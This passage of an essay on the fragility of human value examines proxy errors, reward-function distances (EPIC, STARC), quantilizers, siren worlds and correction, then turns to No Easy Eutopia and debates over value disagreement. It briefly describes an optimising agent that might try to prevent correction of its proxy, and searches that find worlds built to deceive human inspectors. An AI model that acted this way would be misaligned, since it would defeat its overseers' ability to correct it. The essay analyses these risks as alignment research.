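Planning for the worst is much easier when there is a limit on how wrong a proxy can be about any single outcome. Suppose $u'$ and $u$ never differ by more than $e$. Let $w^*$ be the best available outcome by $u$, and let $\hat w$ be the one that scores highest on $u'$, which the agent picks. Then

$$\begin{aligned}u(w^*)&\le u'(w^*)+e\\u'(w^*)&\le u'(\hat w)\\u'(\hat w)&\le u(\hat w)+e\end{aligned}$$

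Together these lines give $u(w^*)\le u(\hat w)+2e$, so the regret is at most $2e$. If a proxy is never off by more than 0.01, the regret is at most 0.02, no matter how powerful the agent is or how sharply the value function varies.

An agent can lose the full $2e$. If two outcomes are worth 0.6 and 0.4 and the proxy scores both at 0.5, each error is 0.1, but the agent has no reason to prefer the better outcome and may lose 0.2 by choosing the worse one.

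The proof depends on only two errors, how far the proxy $u'$ underrates the best outcome and how far it overrates the chosen one. The proxy can rate every other outcome much too low without making the chosen outcome any worse.

Small errors can still add up over time. If $u$ is a sum of rewards, one for each step, and the proxy is wrong by up to 0.01 at every step, the loss can reach 0.02 per step, or 20 over a thousand steps.

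### Close on average

Now suppose there are a million outcomes, with values $u$ evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Let $u'$ equal $u$ everywhere except at the one worthless outcome, where $u'$ is 2. The average error is two divided by a million, or 0.000002, and the correlation between $u$ and $u'$ is 0.99998. An agent that maximises $u'$ picks the worthless outcome, and so gets a value of 0 when it could have had 1.

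Testers would probably miss the error. If they checked 10,000 outcomes at random, they would have a 1% chance of finding it.

A low average error does give some protection, but much less than one might expect. Suppose testers draw outcomes from some distribution and measure the average error $\bar e$. The two errors in the proof above are part of that average, so

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\bar e}{p_{\min}},$$

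where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the outcome they draw least often. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01 among the million outcomes, they would need an average error below 0.00000001. And whatever average error they are willing to accept, short of zero, a disastrous mistake can hide beneath it if the tests reach the bad outcome rarely enough.

Cross and colleagues prove a general version of the example for finite worlds in which all scores lie between 0 and 1. If no outcome is perfect, with a human value of exactly 1, unlimited optimisation drives human value to its minimum even when the proxy's only error is to give the worst outcome a score of 1. If some outcomes are perfect, and the human values take at least three different levels, the proxy must also score every perfect outcome below 1 for this to happen. With 100,000 perfect outcomes in a million, the proxy would need 100,001 wrong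 scores.

That makes value seem less fragile when many outcomes are perfect. But a proxy with fewer errors could still give the worst outcome the same score as the perfect ones, and an agent choosing among these tied outcomes could pick the worst one.

To calculate how often training would produce such a proxy, we would need to know what kind of simplicity a real training process favours. Cross and colleagues note that trained networks tend towards simple functions, and a lone spike takes extra words to describe, so such proxies might be rare. But a measure of simplicity depends on a choice of reference computer, and they point out that this choice can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

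### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *reward function* $r(s,a,s')$ assigns a number to each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The *return* $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward, with rewards $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Developers often learn $r$ from human choices, and they want to know how far the learned function is from the true one before a system optimises it.

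Subtracting one value function from another is a poor way to tell whether they lead to equally good outcomes. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously but doesn't change which policy is best. If the rewards are all tiny, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers, but the policy that was best becomes the worst.

A less obvious change, called *potential shaping*, also makes no difference. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ gives every state a number. For example, it can give a robot a bonus for stepping towards its charger and a penalty for stepping away. Over a long run, the bonuses and penalties cancel, except for a term that depends only on where the robot started.

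Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both kinds of change. They called it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. The calculation starts by removing any shaping:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\bigr],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are random states and actions. It then draws moves from a *coverage distribution* $\mathcal D$, finds the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted functions, and turns it into a distance from 0 to 1:

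$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1,r_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

For a world with finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises $r_2$ instead of $r_1$ has a regret, measured by $r_1$, of at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|r_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1,r_2).$$

Here $\|r_1\|_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. $K$ must be large enough that neither the best policy for $r_1$ nor the best policy for $r_2$ makes any move more than $K$ times as often as $\mathcal D$ samples it.

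The million outcomes, treated as a single state with a million possible actions, show why $K$ matters. The EPIC distance between $u$ and the faulty proxy is only 0.0035. But the agent always picks the worthless outcome, which a uniform $\mathcal D$ samples with a probability of one in a million, so $K$ is a million and the theorem's bound does not rule out this result. Even in a world with only 32 states and 4 actions, $K$ can be as high as 4,096 for a uniform $\mathcal D$. With $\gamma=0.95$, the bound is then about 1.3 million times the product of the reward size and the distance.

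EPIC does have an advantage over watching what a trained agent does. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as it can reach A, it chooses A, as the user would want. If A later becomes unreachable, it chooses C, the user's least favourite, over B. EPIC can detect the difference in advance because it compares the functions on all the moves in $\mathcal D$, including ones that were impossible during training.

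Gleave and colleagues add that no such distance can guarantee a *minimum* regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same, so even a terrible reward function leads to no regret.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, objected that the EPIC theorem compares the regret with the wrong thing. Rewards can be huge while the returns of all possible policies lie close together, as with the prize of 1,000 that an agent could seldom visit. They wanted to know what share of the achievable range an agent might lose. For this they defined a family of distances,

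$$d(r_1,r_2)=m\left(\frac{c(r_1)}{n(c(r_1))},\frac{c(r_2)}{n(c(r_2))}\right).$$

The function $c$ removes potential shaping, along with any change that moves reward between the possible results of an action without altering the average. Dividing by $n$, a measure of size, removes differences of scale, and $m$ measures how far apart the results are. (If $c(r)$ is zero everywhere, they leave it as it is.)

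They prove that every distance of this form has a constant $U$ such that, whenever $r_2$ ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\bigr)\,d(r_1,r_2).$$

The loss also has a matching lower bound. For some constant $L > 0$, there is always a pair of policies that $r_2$ ranks this way and for which the loss is at least $L$ times the same product. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with these up to constant factors. EPIC has neither bound in this form. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and a particular environment in which the agent can reach every state.

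On this account, a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case regret, but the constants relating the two can be so large that a small distance still allows a serious error. If $n$ and $m$ both use the square root of the sum of squares, the faulty proxy for the million outcomes is 0.007 from $u$ on a scale from 0 to 2. If they use the largest single entry instead, the distance is 2, the maximum. Both distances satisfy the theorem, but the first requires $U$ to be at least 144, and this minimum grows with the number of outcomes. Someone who wants to be warned about a single disastrous error still has to choose a distance that gives it enough weight.

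The new distances did well on less contrived cases. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random worlds. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the STARC distance most similar to EPIC. Estimates of the distances are less accurate in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been zero, compared with 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates put the functions in the right order but were too inaccurate to certify that a reward was safe.

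### Proxies that leave something out

Errors of omission have a more definite structure than an arbitrary spike. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world by $L$ attributes, and a person always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so having more of one attribute can mean having less of another. A robot gradually changes the world to raise its score on a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

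Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If the system optimizes a proxy that includes only two of the attributes, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. They found that it ended up lower than at the start for every choice of two.

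They prove that if the world reaches a stable state while the robot optimizes such a proxy, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. This is because as long as any well-being is left, the robot can trade some of it for a little more revenue.

The loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If none of the four attributes the designers care about can fall below zero, the robot sets two of them to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. The best total is 20, with each at 5, so the robot loses 29% of the value.

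Suppose instead that only revenue $A$ and well-being $D$ matter, and that the true value is their sum. The highest possible well-being is $10-A^2/10$, which falls faster as revenue rises. The best total is 12.5. A robot that maximises revenue alone gets a total of 10 if well-being can't go below zero, but about −58 if well-being can fall to −90.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers this kind of case. It requires that, for every level of value, the feasible outcomes at least that good form a closed and bounded set. In other words, pushing any attribute to an extreme must eventually bring the total below any given level. Under that condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will also bring value below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, some incomplete proxies don't do this harm. For example, if each added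 unit of revenue always reduces well-being by exactly one unit, the total stays the same however much the robot increases revenue.

The model assumes that all the attributes compete, but some may not. For example, if advertisers paid only for the attention of contented users, a robot that maximized only revenue would have to keep users contented.

According to Cross and colleagues, Neth objected in 2026 that the model considers too few kinds of proxy, since a designer might include every attribute in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues therefore studied proxies that always favour more of each attribute but may trade them off at the wrong rates. Such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. They prove that some such proxy drives value down to a given level if and only if an outcome on the frontier is that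 bad.

This limits the damage in the recommendation example. If no attribute can go below zero, the worst point on the frontier has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, so an agent with badly wrong weights loses at most half the value. But a frontier can include much worse points. In a restaurant example, Cross and colleagues show that an agent whose goal includes both meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. A proxy can produce the worst outcome of all only if the frontier contains an outcome that no other outcome beats on every attribute, and that beats no other outcome on every attribute. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural.

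### When and why the correlation breaks

The spike and the omitted attribute are particular errors. Extremal Goodhart is the nearest thing to a general argument that slightly wrong values lead to worthless outcomes under strong optimisation. Carlsmith reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. The true and the slightly wrong value functions are similar enough to be correlated within a restricted set of outcomes.
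2. Extreme optimisation searches much harder, over a much larger set.
3. In the larger set the correlation breaks down, so a maximal score on the wrong function tells us nothing about true value.
4. We should therefore expect the chosen outcome to be about as good as a random one.
5. A random arrangement of matter and energy is close to worthless.

He says this argument is not airtight, and that someone would have to say a lot more about when and why the correlation breaks down. Step 3 is only an assertion that it does.

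How much the agent can lose depends on whether any bad outcome has an error large enough to lift it above the good ones, not on the correlation between the two value functions. For the million outcomes, the correlation was 0.99998 over the entire set, but the maximiser lost everything. If each outcome instead has a random error between −0.1 and 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.98, yet the agent can't lose more than 0.2, by the $2e$ bound. If the errors are also independent, it will almost certainly lose less than 0.01.

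A larger search makes this more likely if it keeps turning up bigger errors, but has no effect if the errors stay within a fixed limit. To complete the argument for human values, one would have to show which is true of a real proxy in unfamiliar situations. With the omitted attributes, we can see why the errors keep growing, because the agent gains by giving those attributes up and can always gain a little more.

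Step 4 may also be too optimistic. If the proxy is unrelated to true value, the agent in effect picks at random from the million outcomes, which would give an average value of 0.5. The agent with the faulty proxy did worse than that, and so did the robot that drove well-being to −90.

Carlsmith is also troubled that the argument sets no minimum for how different the two value functions have to be. It would apply even to one person before and after reading a book. Taken to its conclusion, it would imply that you could trust only your present self with the future, which he doesn't accept.

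### Choosing from the top without taking the top

Another reply is to keep the flawed proxy but change how the agent uses it. A *quantilizer*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the options by $u'$ and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of them. In the example of the million outcomes, the top 1% contains 10,000 outcomes, only one of which is worthless.

| Fraction sampled | Outcomes in the pool | Chance of the worthless outcome | Expected true value |
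|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.99 |
| only the highest | 1 | certain | 0 |

The best fraction here is about 0.14%, which gives an expected value of 0.9986. A weaker optimiser would produce mediocre outcomes too often, and a stronger one would carry too great a risk.

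The protection comes from a limit on $K$. A quantilizer can't make any outcome more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so its expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of picking at random from that distribution. This helps only if disasters are rare in that distribution. If the proxy gave 5,000 worthless outcomes a score of 2, half of the best 1% would be worthless. The risk also builds up over repeated decisions, so an agent that ran a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster in each of 10,000 separate decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster.

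Good outcomes mustn't be too rare, either. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers a search in which people inspect possible future worlds and choose the one they like best. A hard enough search finds "marketing worlds", which are optimised to seem good to the inspectors, or "siren worlds", which look irresistible but conceal terrible suffering. Picking at random from all the worlds the inspectors find acceptable would probably avoid both kinds, because they are rare. Searching only a thousand random worlds would avoid them too, but would be unlikely to find a good one. The essay's guess is that finding one would take at least a trillion.

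It suggests searching only among realistic choices instead. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future give about 33 million combinations, few enough that a deceptive world is unlikely to be among them. These combinations are also more likely to include an acceptable world than the same number of random worlds. This no longer works if one of the decisions is to switch on an AI that itself optimises for the inspectors' approval.

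### Correction, permission and pooled judgement

Grace's reply was that people could keep correcting AI systems, so the result would depend on the speed of correction and the speed at which AI gained influence. As a simple model, suppose AI systems add 0.02 to the accumulated loss of value each year, and people then undo a fraction $c$ of the total. The loss settles at

$$\frac{(1-c)\times0.02}{c}.$$

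If people undo half of it every year, the loss stays at 0.02, but if they undo only a twentieth, the loss rises to 0.38. If they can no longer correct anything, all the value is gone in fifty years.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give this reply some theoretical support. In their model, a person who changes the proxy at regular intervals, based on how the robot has allocated resources so far, can end up better off even if the robot takes the least helpful route that its proxy allows. The robot in that model changes the world gradually, so the person has time to see well-being fall and add it to the proxy.

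Correction therefore works only if people notice a loss, the loss is reversible, and they still have the power to reverse it. If the worthless outcome among the million were a bad month for a company, one correction would be enough, because the best outcome has the next-highest score. If it were human extinction, nobody would be left to make the correction. Cross and colleagues also worry that an agent maximising a proxy might try to prevent the correction, since switching to a new proxy would lower its score on the present one.

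Steve Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that an AI that understood and respected people's wish for autonomy and control would ask before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then change course even if the AI had become very powerful very quickly. The AI would not need an accurate picture of everything people value, but it would need to recognise which steps are irreversible and keep asking when its proxy for those values favoured acting at once.

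The people the AI asked would also have to judge its proposal correctly. Anyone could reject an obviously worthless outcome, but if the AI searches for the proposal people are most likely to approve, it may find a siren world, which looks very good but is actually bad. Asking permission protects people better when the AI describes the plan it already favours than when it chooses a plan for its appeal.

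Carlsmith argues that whether many AI systems with different values would be safer than one depends on the values, since a world of competing staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers might be little better than a world of paperclips. How the systems share power also matters. Suppose ten agents each have a nearly perfect proxy for value, but each proxy adds 2 to the score of a different nearly worthless outcome. If the agents divide the world's resources and each maximises its own proxy, they waste all ten shares. If they average their scores and act together, each of those bad outcomes scores only about 0.2, and they choose the outcome that is actually best. Averaging would not help if all ten had learned the same mistake from the same data.

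## How many possible futures come close to the best one

One can study the fragility of value by counting how many possible futures are nearly as good as the best one, instead of measuring how far apart two outcomes are. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider the futures humanity might have if it survives, weight each by how likely it is, and ask what share achieve most of the available value. The weights assume that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome, whatever it may be.

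They define three kinds of future:

- A *best feasible future* is one at or above the 99.99th percentile of this distribution, ranked by how good the futures are.
- A *near-best future*, or *eutopia*, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future.
- A *mostly-great future* has at least 50% of that value.

These percentages get their meaning from a scale based on gambles. Extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. A future has value $p$ if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance $p$ of a best feasible future and a chance $1-p$ of extinction.

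Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures is even mostly great. This is startling on their scale, because if a wonderful future is worth only 0.4, a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that we could hope for such a gamble and still think it wrong to choose it, because of the risk to other people. The scale assumes that we can rank any two prospects, so it doesn't work for anyone who thinks that some outcomes are on a par.

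### A utopia with one thing wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask readers to picture a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing safely, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

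This future could still miss most of the achievable value because of a single flaw that its inhabitants never notice. For example, its population could be the wrong size. Suppose the same resources could support either a billion people with a welfare of 100 each or a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each. On the *total view*, which adds up everyone's welfare, the larger population is ten times better. On a *critical-level view*, each person contributes their welfare minus some positive critical level, so people below that level make the outcome worse. If the critical level is 2, the smaller population is worth 98 billion and the larger one is worth minus a trillion.

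Another possible flaw is how society treats digital beings, if software can have moral status. They could eventually far outnumber biological people. If people own them as they own software today, the digital beings may be much worse off than they could have been, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. But if they all get the vote, they may soon control society because their population would grow so fast. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might then think the future had lost almost all the value it could have had.

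Society could also act on the wrong theory of wellbeing. *Hedonists* think wellbeing consists of good experiences, *preference-satisfactionists* think it consists of getting what one wants, and *objective-list theorists* think that goods such as knowledge and friendship also matter. Today these theories recommend similar things, since health, money and education help people whichever theory is true. But a civilisation that could design new minds might fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow. An objective-list theorist might consider this future nearly worthless, while a hedonist might consider a future of friendship and achievement wasteful, because the same resources could have supported more bliss.

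Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one thing from a good future. In this case, two opposite policies are each disastrous on some moral view, so there may be no safe option. But this disagreement between views doesn't show that value is fragile on any one of them. A convinced hedonist fears only one of the two resulting futures, and that future differs from her ideal in almost every life it contains, which is a large change.

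Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that unnoticed flaws are common. They point out that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, often without recognising them as wrong. They think that factory farming, in which tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with other moral views see other catastrophes in the present. Opponents of abortion, for example, point to more than 70 million abortions a year. This history shows that societies often make large moral mistakes, though some of those mistakes were much more than small departures from a good society.

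### Multiplying and averaging

To explain how one flaw could do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future might be a product of many factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity:

$$V=f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_N.$$

If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a future can do well on average and still be far from the best.

| Ten factors | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
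| All at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Five at 1 and five at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

A future with ten factors at 0.9 is near-best if we average the factors, but not even mostly great if we multiply them. Ten modest shortfalls cause the loss in that row, whereas a single large one is enough in the last row.

In their toy model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The expected average of the factors is 0.5 however many there are, but their expected product is $2^{-N}$, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, the best feasible future on their definition has a product of about 0.64, so a mostly-great future needs at least half that, or 0.32. About 0.6% of futures reach this threshold, compared with about 62% that would be mostly great if value were the average of the same five factors.

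The result also depends on the assumption that the five factors are independent. They might instead rise and fall together, perhaps because some societies are wiser than others and get more things right. If the factors were always equal, about 13% of futures would be mostly great, even though we still multiply the factors together.

To support treating value as a product of factors, Moorhouse and MacAskill point to wealth, which is distributed roughly as if many factors multiplied to produce it. They also suggest that if someone's life is going very well except for severe depression or chronic pain, their wellbeing may be closer to that of an ordinary life than to that of the best life. These analogies make multiplication plausible for some goods. But someone who thinks that a happy life without freedom keeps half its value would set the factor for freedom no lower than 0.5, so a lack of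 freedom alone couldn't remove more than half the value.

They also suggest why great futures seem closer than they are. People often think that one more improvement would make life nearly perfect, then raise their standards when they get it. We might make the same mistake about whole societies. But people living in a near-best future might also raise their standards and so underrate it.

### Fussy and easygoing views

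The product is only one way to value a future, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also survey moral views more generally. They call a view *fussy* if mostly-great futures are very unlikely by its standards (say, a probability below 1%), and *easygoing* to the extent that such futures are likely.

On *unbounded* views, there is no limit to how good a world could be. On the most plausible of these, they argue, the greatest achievable value is proportional to the available resources. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

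Filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because the best way to use resources may be far better than nearly all the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that experiences vary widely, but it is weak evidence about how much value a future civilisation could get from a given amount of energy.

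*Bounded* views, on which value has an upper limit, seem more forgiving but can be just as fussy in practice. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only very slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that flattens out is almost a straight line, so the view is in practice a proportional one.

That leaves limits on the difference humanity itself makes. Here the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let one unit of good be the amount in a common-sense utopia around one star, with $g$ units of good and $h$ units of bad in total. Suppose that each further unit of good closes half of the remaining gap to the limit. We can apply the limit to the goods and bads separately or to the balance between them:

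$$V_{\text{separate}}=(1-2^{-g})-(1-2^{-h}),\qquad V_{\text{joint}}=1-2^{-(g-h)}.$$

A single common-sense utopia with nothing bad in it is worth 0.5 on both formulas. If a civilisation fills all $10^{22}$ stars within reach, and everything is good except around two of them, the joint formula gives a value of almost exactly 1. The separate formula gives 0.25, because the value of the goods has nearly reached its limit while the first few bads still count in full. With ten bad stars, the separate value falls to 0.001.

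| Kind of view | What a mostly-great future requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, proportional to resources | Most galaxies, used in almost the best way | Fussy |
| Bounded for the whole universe | The same in practice | Fussy |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, goods and bads separate | Almost nothing bad anywhere | Fussy |
| Bounded for humanity's contribution, goods and bads joint | Somewhat more good than bad | Easygoing |

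Moorhouse and MacAskill think the easygoing view in the last row has serious problems. If a million galaxies of misery exactly balance the goods elsewhere, the joint value is 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star raises it to 0.5. They find it strange that such a tiny change could turn a worthless future into a mostly-great one. Similarity-based supervenience also rules out such a jump. The view may also favour extinction if there is no limit to how bad things can get, since a small chance of a terrible future could then outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

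Fussy views also face objections. A proportional view, for example, implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill recognise that many people would reject the view for that reason. Three of the four kinds of view in the table are fussy, but the four kinds needn't be equally plausible, so we can't infer from that count how likely fussiness is to be correct.

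Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what to do if we are unsure which view is right. Suppose we give equal weight to one unbounded and two bounded views, on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, so common-sense utopia would be mostly great. They reject this calculation because it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe is vastly larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery should have made us give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight when choosing between the same earthly options, which they find absurd. The methods they prefer give the unbounded view more influence, but they call such comparisons very thorny and don't push a strong conclusion.

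### A narrow target without a cliff

Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that the target is narrow, it doesn't follow that value is fragile. On the proportional view, a civilisation that uses all 20 billion galaxies perfectly and then loses one gives up only a 20-billionth of the value. Most futures fall short because they are very far from the best one, like the agent that walked down a gentle slope for a thousand units. Similarly, if value is a product of several factors, lowering one factor by 1% lowers the value by only 1%.

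Value could also be fragile even if most likely futures were close to the best one. If 99% of them were nearly equal in value, eutopia would be easy to reach, but a small change to a future at the edge of that group could still be disastrous.

The loss from pursuing slightly wrong values depends on whether the best uses of resources are similar to one another. Suppose that only one in a billion possible designs for a mind yields more than half as much value per unit of energy as the best design. If those good designs are all small variations on one another, an agent with a slightly wrong idea of the best would probably still choose one of them. If they are scattered among useless designs, a small error could lead the agent to choose a useless one. We can't tell which is true just from knowing that good designs are rare.

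A future with "a small fraction of the best" feasible value could still be far better than Yudkowsky's "almost nothing of worth". In the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could be wildly better than the present, and that it would be a mistake to think of it as barren, because all its joy and discovery would be real. So one can think that nearly all likely futures fall far short of the best and that many of them would still be wonderful.

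A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. The first essay's distribution does not account for this deliberate effort.

A reader in the 2026 discussion accepted that the target was narrow but questioned whether anyone should aim at it. The reader argued that if humanity will probably miss the target, it might do better to improve society step by step and settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who warned that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal. Moorhouse replied that making great futures more likely is a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, rather than a goal to pursue regardless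 of the consequences. He hoped that both approaches would usually lead to similar actions, such as preventing any small group from gaining too much power.

### Would our descendants fail the test too?

If only a narrow range of values leads to a good future, changes in human values could be as dangerous as an AI with the wrong values. The economist Robin Hanson (2025) makes this objection in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, though he is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rather than to *No Easy Eutopia*. In his summary of the book, training a mind tells us little about what it will want once it is far more powerful. He summarises the rest of the argument as saying that the mind will probably want something for which it would kill us, and that its future will contain little of worth because few states of mind are happy or valuable.

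Hanson thinks this argument proves too much. Selection and culture will change our descendants as well, and we can't predict what they will want either. By the same reasoning, they will have little joy and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people told him that AI differs because it may change faster, or because human desires are harder to reshape. He replied that culture also changes people's values quite quickly and makes human desires very pliable. He also saw no reason to measure the speed of change by the clock instead of by how much the creatures experience.

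He doubts three of the book's assumptions. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that we can infer at least something about what a mind will want from how it was trained, and that people may have a long time to observe AI systems and reward good behaviour.

In January 2026, readers of Hanson's essay debated how predictable values are. Falk Lieder argued that a liking for ice cream was foreseeable because evolution gave animals simple detectors for useful things such as sugar, which a new food could trigger. Developers might therefore be able to predict many similar failures in AI systems. Erich Grunewald doubted that anyone could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection, though he agreed that failures of some kind are likely.

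Hanson's objection is strongest against anyone who thinks that every change in values is ruinous but doesn't worry about future generations. One can avoid it by saying how large a change has to be to be ruinous. Our descendants will probably inherit brains that feel pleasure and pain, at least for a while, and an AI might not have anything similar. One can also accept part of his conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that human values could drift until they are worthless, but also that people might keep the values of the early twenty-first century and miss out on moral progress. In the 2026 discussion, Moorhouse contrasted people who think a great future must stay recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different, and Hanson's argument will trouble the first group much more.

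### People with different values

The same problem arises between people alive today. Some of Carlsmith's friends accept endlessly repeated bliss or experience machines. If they still did so after reflection, and if Yudkowsky's verdicts on such futures are right, these friends would be little better than paperclip maximisers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Carlsmith adds that many human wishes are selfish or partial. For example, Bob and Sally may agree completely about what a good life is, but each wants it for themselves.

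One reply is that people would converge on the same values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares describes the first AI minds as messy tangles whose final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts, and Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like people. Convergence would have to change what people do as well as what they believe, since Bob could agree that Sally's life matters as much as his and still keep everything for himself.

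People who continue to disagree could share resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical dispute between animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of complete victory, and the outcome is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Each side's expected value is then 50. They could instead agree to remove the suffering animals that the ecologists care about least and keep some of every species, which might give each side 60 for certain.

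Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is partial agreement followed by trade of this kind. But the gains from trade may have to be very large. If ten groups with proportional values divide the galaxies equally and each cares only about its own share, each gets 0.1 of its best feasible value. Trade would have to multiply that by five for any of them to consider the future mostly great. Threats are another problem, because a group might gain more by threatening to destroy what others value than by offering them something.

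Respect for other people's autonomy would make sharing much easier. Suppose half of what you value about the future is that people get to shape their own part of it, and the other half is how much of it suits your taste. If ten groups divided the future equally and everyone were free, you would get $0.5+0.5\times0.1=0.55$ of the value of your ideal future, without any trade. This depends on people still respecting autonomy after reflection. That respect also protects only those who have a share of their own, so it would need limits to stop someone from creating beings in their share and making them suffer.

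Sharing is easiest if values *saturate*, meaning that extra resources matter less and less. If a person could get 99% of what she wants from one galaxy, ten billion such people could all be nearly satisfied and still leave half of the 20 billion galaxies to people with proportional values. Carlsmith points out that people's selfish wishes might saturate and leave room for more generous ones, but he regards this too as an unproven hypothesis. He also asks whether developers could give an AI values that saturate.

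Carlsmith thinks much of the problem comes from imagining that one agent takes over and optimises everything. Human societies have never depended on everyone having identical values. They rely partly on checks and balances, so that people don't have to trust their neighbours with unlimited power. But he warns that a balance of power isn't enough if everyone who holds power is indifferent to you.

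One reader of his essay tested that worry against population growth. Every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, but the reader doubted that an Earth with 800 million people would be better for him than one with 8 billion. He thought that adding many AI systems might also leave him no worse off, unless they were warlike, stayed outside human culture or formed a coalition against people.
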